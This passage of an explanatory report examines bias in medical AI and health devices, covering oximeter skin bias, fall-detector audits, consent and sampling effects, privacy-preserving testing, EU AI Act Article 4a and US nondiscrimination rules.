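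Changing the sensor avoids this trade-off if it removes the cause of the error. Ordinary oximeters use LEDs, which emit a range of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs some of these more strongly than others. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, used published error rates to model how single-wavelength light could reduce the bias. In a small clinical study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a laser prototype showed almost no difference by skin pigment. If anything, it read slightly higher for people with light skin when oxygen was low. The device was still experimental, but the result suggests that the bias comes from design choices that engineers can change.

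### When equal performance means worse performance

A common objection to fairness targets is that the easiest way to meet them may be to make a system worse. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of falls from standing and 70% of falls from wheelchairs. The manufacturer could close the gap by making the alarm less sensitive to falls from standing, until it caught only 70% of those too. The alarm would then miss 250 more of every 1,000 falls from standing, and wheelchair users would be no safer. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticised this practice, known as levelling down, in a 2023 paper on fair machine learning.

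Equal results can also hide a product that works badly for everybody. *Accuracy of the Apple Watch Series 4 and Fitbit Versa* (Danielsson, Vergeer and colleagues, 2024) measured how much energy 20 wheelchair users and 20 people without a disability used while pushing a wheelchair on a treadmill. The Apple Watch was wrong by about 30% in both groups, which was not accurate enough for either. The Fitbit, which had no wheelchair setting, was wrong by 73.9% for wheelchair users and 44.7% for the others, although the main statistical model found no significant difference between the groups.

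The objection is a good reason not to make a small gap the goal, but it does not justify ignoring the gap. A hospital buying fall alarms could set a minimum detection rate for every group, then ask the manufacturer to improve the alarm for the group with the worst results. If the manufacturer cannot reach the minimum for wheelchair users, it should say so on the label and not sell them the alarm as protection. People who walk could keep the more sensitive version in the meantime, because taking it away would not help wheelchair users.

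If a clinic has only 100 therapy places and finds that its software has ranked older patients too low, correcting the ranking will take places from some younger patients. This would not be levelling down, because those places would go to older patients. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how much each group needs the therapy and benefits from it, so the clinic has to measure both before it changes the ranking.

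## Testing for unfairness when the test needs sensitive data

Comparing how well a system works for different groups of patients requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. Data minimisation often gives a manufacturer a good reason not to collect that information, and without it the comparison is impossible.

In 2020, Gemma Galdon Clavell and colleagues published an audit of REM!X, a wellbeing app from the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. To comply with data minimisation, the app did not collect its users' gender, age, ethnicity or other protected attributes, so the auditors could not compare its recommendations across groups. Instead, they held focus groups with the developers and read users' comments in the app store. This showed them where bias was possible but not how much there was.

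The legal obstacle is smaller for some attributes. Age and sex are not special category data under the GDPR, so a company can test for differences between men and women under the ordinary rules. Ethnic origin is special category data. Disability usually is too, because it reveals something about a person's health.

### How refusals distort a test

Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 patients who wear a fall detector whether it may use their records and ethnic origin for a bias audit. The patients who agree include 640 of the 800 in the majority group (80%) and 100 of the 200 in a minority group (50%). The minority group was 20% of the patients asked but is only 13.5% of those in the audit.

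If a tenth of the participants in each group fall, the results might look like this:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 640 | 100 |
| Falls | 64 | 10 |
| Falls detected | 58 | 8 |
| Sensitivity (share of falls detected) | 91% | 80% |
| 95% confidence interval | About 81% to 96% | About 44% to 97% |

The audit cannot show whether the detector works equally well for both groups or misses half of the minority group's falls. A manufacturer could truthfully report "no significant difference" without having shown that the detector is fair.

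Full consent would not have solved this. With all 200 minority patients and 16 of 20 falls detected, the interval would still run from about 56% to 94%. The number of falls *n* needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d* is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 246 falls. If one participant in ten falls and half of those invited agree to take part, the hospital would have to invite about 4,900 minority patients, but it has only 200. It would need to pool results with other hospitals or collect them for many years.

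A larger sample does not correct the bias that arises when people who decline differ from those who agree. Suppose the 100 minority patients who declined were frailer and had 20 falls, of which the detector caught only 10. Its true sensitivity for the whole minority group would be 18 out of 30, or 60%, rather than the 80% found in the audit. Repeating the audit in 50 similar hospitals would make the confidence interval much narrower, but the estimate would still be about 80%.

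### Who declines

The consent rates in this example are more pessimistic than some research suggests. In 2006, David Wendler and colleagues reviewed 20 health studies that reported consent rates by race or ethnicity. The studies covered more than 70,000 people, mostly in the United States, and differences between groups were generally small. In the three studies that only observed or interviewed people, 82% of African Americans and 84% of non-Hispanic white people agreed to take part. The reviewers concluded that researchers should worry less about whether minorities are willing to take part and more about whether they are invited. However, people may respond differently when a wheelchair company asks for their ethnic origin than when a university invites them to join a study.

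Illness may skew a sample of stroke patients more than ethnicity does. In 2004, Jack Tu and colleagues reported that a Canadian stroke registry that needed each patient's consent had enrolled 39% of eligible patients in its first phase and 51% in its second. Of the enrolled patients, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. Many of the missing patients had not refused, and some had died or gone home before a nurse could ask them. If a fall detector works worst for the sickest patients, testing it on such a registry would make it look better than it is.

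The direction of the distortion is hard to predict. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records. About two-thirds of the 161,604 patients had agreed, and they differed from those who had not, but in no consistent way. A hospital therefore cannot correct its results with a standard formula. It can at least compare the age, sex and fall rate of participants with totals for all its patients, and publish the comparison with the audit.

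How staff ask for the information also affects who provides it. In a 2005 study at a Chicago clinic by David Baker and colleagues, about 80% of patients agreed that healthcare providers should collect data on race and ethnicity, but 28% felt significant discomfort about giving their own to a clerk. Black patients were less comfortable than white patients. Explaining that the clinic would use the answers to monitor the quality of care helped more than saying that someone else required the answers. A question about ethnic origin should therefore come with an explanation of why it is being asked, and patients should be able to skip it and still get the device.

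### What coarser and noisier data cost small groups

A hospital might record ethnic origin in broader categories to protect its patients, but this can hide the difference the audit is meant to find. Suppose an oximeter detects 90% of 150 episodes of low oxygen in patients with light skin and 60% of 50 episodes in patients with dark skin. If the hospital records all these patients as "minority ethnic", the audit will show a detection rate of 82.5%, which looks only slightly worse than the 90% it might find in the majority.

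Reducing a system's own input data can also affect people unequally. In 2020, Asia Biega and colleagues tested how much data recommendation systems need about each user. When they removed data, average performance often fell only slightly, but it fell much more for some users than for others. The study did not involve patients, so a hospital can't use it to predict how a gait model would behave, but the results are a reason to check the worst-affected patients before accepting a small average loss.

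There is more direct evidence that differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. The technique limits how much each example can change the model during training, and adds noise. A model usually makes larger errors on people it has rarely seen, so their examples would change it most, and the limit reduces their influence more than that of others. The noise can then obscure the influence they have left. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2019 that software for classifying faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker faces than on lighter ones when trained with differential privacy. Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained this way on hospital data became much less accurate, and that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on their predictions.

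Noise in published counts can also distort the audit. In the example above, an error of two in the count of detected falls could change the minority's sensitivity from 80% to 60% or 100%. A hospital that adds noise to protect small groups needs data from more people in those groups, or it should give the exact figures only to a regulator.

### What Article 4a allows

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act to let organisations use special category data to detect and correct bias. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The Act already gave a similar permission, but only to providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers, such as hospitals, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk.

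Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data for the bias checks that the Act requires of them. Everyone else may use it only to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A missed fall clearly affects health and safety, and an AI scribe might too if it misunderstands patients with certain accents when they describe their medicines.

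Article 4a relies on the GDPR's substantial public interest condition, so an organisation that meets its terms does not also need the patient's explicit consent under Article 9. A hospital that already holds data on its patients' ethnic origin could therefore include in the test those who would never have answered a request for consent, which would remove one source of distortion. But Article 4a does not oblige patients to state their ethnic origin, so gaps in the records will remain. The hospital also still needs a lawful basis under Article 6 and has to tell patients how it uses their data.

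Any such use must be "strictly necessary". For the fall detector, the hospital could work through the test in this order:

1. Identify a plausible cause of unequal performance. If the detector might fail for people who walk slowly, walking speed is a better thing to test than ethnic origin.
2. Try data outside the special categories, such as age and sex.
3. Try anonymised or synthetic data.
4. If these cannot answer the question, choose the few sensitive attributes that can, and calculate how many patients the audit needs.

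The last step sets a minimum as well as a maximum for the amount of data. Using the ethnic origin of 50,000 patients would be hard to justify if 5,000 were enough. An audit with only ten falls is also hard to justify, because it exposes patients' data without being able to detect unfairness.

All of the following safeguards apply, whoever runs the test:

| Safeguard in Article 4a | What it could mean for the hospital's audit |
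|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The hospital tries these first and keeps the results |
| Technical limits on reuse, with state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and analysts cannot copy ethnic origin into other files |
| Strict, documented access for authorised people only | Two named analysts with a duty of confidentiality, and a log of what they open |
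| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | The manufacturer gets totals for each group, never an individual patient's ethnic origin |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | The hospital deletes the audit file, though ethnic origin may stay in the medical record for other lawful reasons |
| Written reasons | The hospital's processing records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do |

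The ban on access by other parties could cause problems for hospitals, because few have statisticians who can audit an AI system and many store their data with a cloud company. Article 4a does not define "other parties". The GDPR's term "third party" excludes processors, so a contractor working on the hospital's instructions may be allowed access. A cautious hospital would ask its regulator first.

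A software update can introduce a new bias a year after the hospital has corrected the old one and deleted the sensitive data used to find it. The hospital should therefore keep the group totals and the audit method so that it can repeat the audit with fresh data.

### The dispute over Article 4a

The EU says it made the change because the companies that build high-risk systems are not the only source of bias. A manufacturer might test its fall-risk software carefully, but a hospital might then set a threshold that works badly for its own patients, a problem only the hospital can see. The EU's own example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and wrongly shuts out certain groups. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), thinks Article 4a may give companies a clearer way to test for discrimination in uses such as healthcare triage.

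The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the extension in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted that testing puts the people whose data it uses at some risk, but pointed out that an uncorrected bias may put many more people at risk once the system is on the market. But they wanted the draft to require that the use of sensitive data be "strictly necessary" rather than just "necessary". For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the permission to biases with sufficiently serious effects. They also asked for concrete examples and insisted that data protection authorities supervise this processing.

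The final law goes a good way towards meeting these objections. Parliament and the Council insisted on strict necessity, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Article 4a lists the kinds of bias that can justify using the data. But it sets no threshold for how serious or likely a bias must be, and its only example is not medical, so a hospital that wants to test an AI scribe will have to judge that itself.

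European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed the change alongside Amnesty International and other organisations. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that even with safeguards, the law makes using sensitive data in AI development more normal. EDRi considers pseudonymisation weak protection for detailed data because AI tools are getting better at re-identifying people. It also sees a gap in oversight, because most of the AI Act's duties don't apply to systems outside the high-risk category and regulators will find misuse harder to detect.

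The objection to pseudonymisation is strong for movement data, because a patient can be identified by her walk. But detecting a bias usually takes much less data than correcting it. To compare sensitivity between groups, the hospital needs only the patient's group, the date of each fall, which could be replaced with a number, and whether the detector noticed the fall. Correcting the detector may require retraining it on full recordings labelled with ethnic origin, which are far more revealing. A hospital should therefore decide separately whether to test for bias and whether to correct it, and seek to justify correction only if the test finds a problem.

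EDRi is partly right about oversight. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the GDPR continues to apply, so data protection authorities can still enforce it. However, providers of systems outside the high-risk category do not have to produce the technical documentation that would help an authority notice misuse. Publishing a short notice of each audit that uses Article 4a, with its purpose, size and data deletion date, would partly make up for this.

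### Ways to test with less sensitive data

Several audit methods do not require giving the manufacturer a list of patients and their ethnic origins, and each avoids a different problem.

| Method | What it avoids | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy for ethnicity | Asking patients | Wrong labels, and the law may treat the guess as sensitive data too |
| Synthetic data | Using real patients' records in the test | It contains no new evidence about rare groups |
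| Trusted third party | Giving the manufacturer sensitive data | Somebody still holds the data, and Article 4a may forbid the transfer |
| Encrypted computation | Letting any one organisation see individual answers | Small samples, missing answers and high technical demands |
| Voluntary test panel | Collecting sensitive data from ordinary users | Volunteers may differ from patients, and panels cannot easily capture real falls |

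#### Guessing ethnicity from names and addresses

The best-known American proxy, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with the population of their neighbourhood:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means that the results for all groups are then scaled to add up to one. The method assumes that, within a group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

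Wrong guesses can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a fall detector catches 90% of 640 falls in the majority and 70% of 100 falls in the minority. If the proxy labels 95% of the majority's falls and 70% of the minority's correctly, the audit will show rates of 89% and 76%, a gap of 13 percentage points instead of 20. Jiahao Chen and colleagues showed in 2019 that proxies can also exaggerate a gap, because the people they mislabel are not a random selection. For example, a proxy may mislabel members of a minority who live in mostly white areas, and they may have better access to care than those it labels correctly.

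In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information can count as special category data. A hospital that guesses a patient's ethnic origin from her surname may therefore face the same restrictions as one that asks her, and she has no chance to correct a wrong guess. A hospital also can't infer disability from a surname.

#### Synthetic data and trusted third parties

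Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. Developers can use them to check that the audit software works, or to simulate a slower walk and see when a step counter stops counting. But if a generator is trained on ten falls in a minority group, the 1,000 more it can produce will narrow the confidence interval without adding any information about that group.

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed in 2017 that a trusted third party could hold the protected attributes. The manufacturer would send it coded results, and the third party would match them with patients' ethnic origin and return only totals. This would also make it harder for the manufacturer to hide a bad result. But Article 4a bars both hospitals and manufacturers from passing special category data to another party. Patients would probably have to give their ethnic origin directly to the third party with explicit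 consent, which brings back the problem of refusals.

A hospital that already holds the data can play this role itself. It receives the detector's results, runs the comparison and sends the manufacturer the totals. It should combine or withhold very small totals, since a total of one could identify a patient.

#### Encrypted computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result together without revealing their data to one another. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues showed in 2018 that organisations can use it to check a model for unfairness, and to train a fairer one, while protected attributes stay encrypted.

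A simple version splits each answer into two numbers. Suppose a detector missed three falls, and the auditors want to know how many of the patients belonged to a minority. Each patient's phone records 1 for yes or 0 for no, picks two random numbers that add up to that value, and sends one to the hospital and the other to a university.

| Patient | Answer | Sent to the hospital | Sent to the university |
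|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | −36 |
| B | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 58 | −57 |
| Total | 2 | 83 | −81 |

The hospital and the university then exchange only their totals and subtract one from the other, which gives 83 − 81 = 2. Neither can work out an individual answer from its own column, as long as they don't compare rows. Real systems choose the numbers from a fixed range that wraps round like a clock, so that a number's size reveals nothing about the answer.

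This protects patients well during the calculation, but it makes a bad result harder to investigate, because engineers cannot look up which of the minority group's falls the detector missed and find out what those falls had in common.

#### Voluntary test panels

A manufacturer can instead pay a panel of volunteers, drawn from every group, to test the device and share sensitive data with explicit consent. Other users can then keep that information private. The panel can include as many people from a small group as the test requires, so it handles small groups better than the other methods do.

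Volunteer panels work well for oximeters and step counters, which can be tested in an afternoon, but less well for fall detectors. Testers should not ask a frail 80-year-old to fall on purpose, and a young volunteer dropping onto a mattress does not fall like a stroke patient. A manufacturer could use a panel to test the sensor, then ask hospitals to report totals for real falls. This combination seems best for most movement devices because only people who volunteer provide detailed sensitive data.

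### Who has to test, and from when

Article 4a permits bias testing but, for most organisations, does not require it. The duty comes from Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. A company selling a gait model for stroke rehabilitation could hardly meet this standard with data from healthy 29-year-olds.

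These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk.

| System | Likely position | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that decides who is eligible for public healthcare services, or sorts emergency patients | High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 |
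| AI medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, such as much diagnostic software | High-risk as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Device that the manufacturer may assess itself | Usually not high-risk as a product | No Article 10 duty |
| AI scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not high-risk | No Article 10 duty |

An intelligent wheelchair could fall in the third row. The AI Act's category for products depends on whether device law requires an outside assessment, and EU device law has generally put powered wheelchairs in its lowest risk class, which doesn't need one. This would be an odd result, because a chair that steers itself could injure its user. The manufacturer would have to check whether the chair's software puts it in a higher class.

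A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to launch products before the deadline. A fall detector that first goes on sale in July 2028 could remain on the market for years without the bias checks required of a competitor launched a month later. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which should help patients of public hospitals.

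The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for delay were at least partly objective, but worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights. Hospitals can demand results by group in their purchasing contracts without waiting, and manufacturers can already use Article 4a to produce them.

### Two kinds of impact assessment

The GDPR also requires a hospital to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, which includes using health data on a large scale. The hospital must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. A bias audit that uses special category data on a large scale will often need one too.

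The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for systems that are high-risk because of their use. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. A public hospital would need an assessment for software that decides who is eligible for rehabilitation, but not for a fall detector that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, even though the detector could also work badly for some groups.

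The 2026 changes allow a hospital to reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. DLA Piper sees this as a way to avoid duplication and stresses that the two assessments remain separate. EDRi fears that organisations will cite the data protection assessment and skip the fundamental rights one. It argues that data protection assessments in practice tend to focus on data security, while some harms have nothing to do with personal data. For example, software that ranks patients for therapy could store every record securely and still rank disabled patients too low.

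Neither assessment requires a hospital to measure error rates by group, so it could write only that older patients "may be affected". To be useful, an assessment should state which groups the provider tested, how many people were in each and what the hospital will measure after it starts using the system.

### Medical devices may leave the AI Act's main rules

The August 2028 date for medical devices may never take effect in its present form. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising EU device law in an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). The revision would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). Medical devices might then no longer be subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, 2026).

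The trade association MedTech Europe reports that, during the negotiations on the 2026 changes, Parliament wanted to move the AI rules for devices into device law, while the Council wanted both sets of rules to apply. The Council prevailed, and the industry now sees the device revision as its main opportunity to secure the move, which would give manufacturers a single procedure to follow. The Standing Committee of European Doctors, CPME (2026), wants the AI Act to keep applying to medical devices and argues that the Act already contains ways to avoid duplication.

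Parliament's health committee has kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text before it could become law.

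The Commission would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of regulated products. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B, and Articles 10 and 4a are not among them. Unless lawmakers write equivalents into device law, a manufacturer could lose both the duty to look for bias and the clearest legal basis for using sensitive data to do so.

A smaller change is possible even if the revision fails. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements there, including those on data. Device law requires manufacturers to show that a product is safe and performs as intended. Its protection against bias may match the Act's, depending on whether it makes manufacturers report results for each group.

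### The American rule on decision tools

In the United States, the duty falls on those who use the tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* lists the protected grounds as race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". These range from flowcharts and risk calculators to AI and the software in medical devices, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

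The rule has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic as an input.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The duty to search for risky tools therefore covers a calculator that adjusts its result for a patient's race, but it may not cover a step counter that fails for people with rollators, because the device doesn't use disability as an input. The general ban still applies to the step counter, but the rule doesn't require the hospital to look for the problem. American hospitals that choose to look face fewer legal obstacles, because HIPAA lets them use records they already hold to assess the quality of their care without asking each patient.

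The 2024 regulation's rule on decision tools remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down other provisions, which extended sex discrimination to gender identity, as HHS (2026) announced in June. According to PRIA's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*, the department's notice leaves the rest of the regulation in place.

A second change could matter more for AI. In July 2026 the department removed liability for "disparate impact" from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, notes that the change took effect immediately, without public consultation. HHS (2026) presented it as restoring equal protection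 for all. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines what it could mean for racial and ethnic health disparities.

Most algorithmic bias is unintentional. Nobody designed the cost-based program in the 2019 *Science* study to rank Black patients too low. If regulators had to prove intent, they could do little about such a program, even when the figures clearly showed bias. It is not yet settled how far the July change limits the separate rule on decision tools, which rests on Section 1557. The change leaves the department's disability rules intact, so a stroke patient whose hospital relies on a device that cannot detect her walking may be in a stronger legal position than a patient whose oximeter misreads dark skin.
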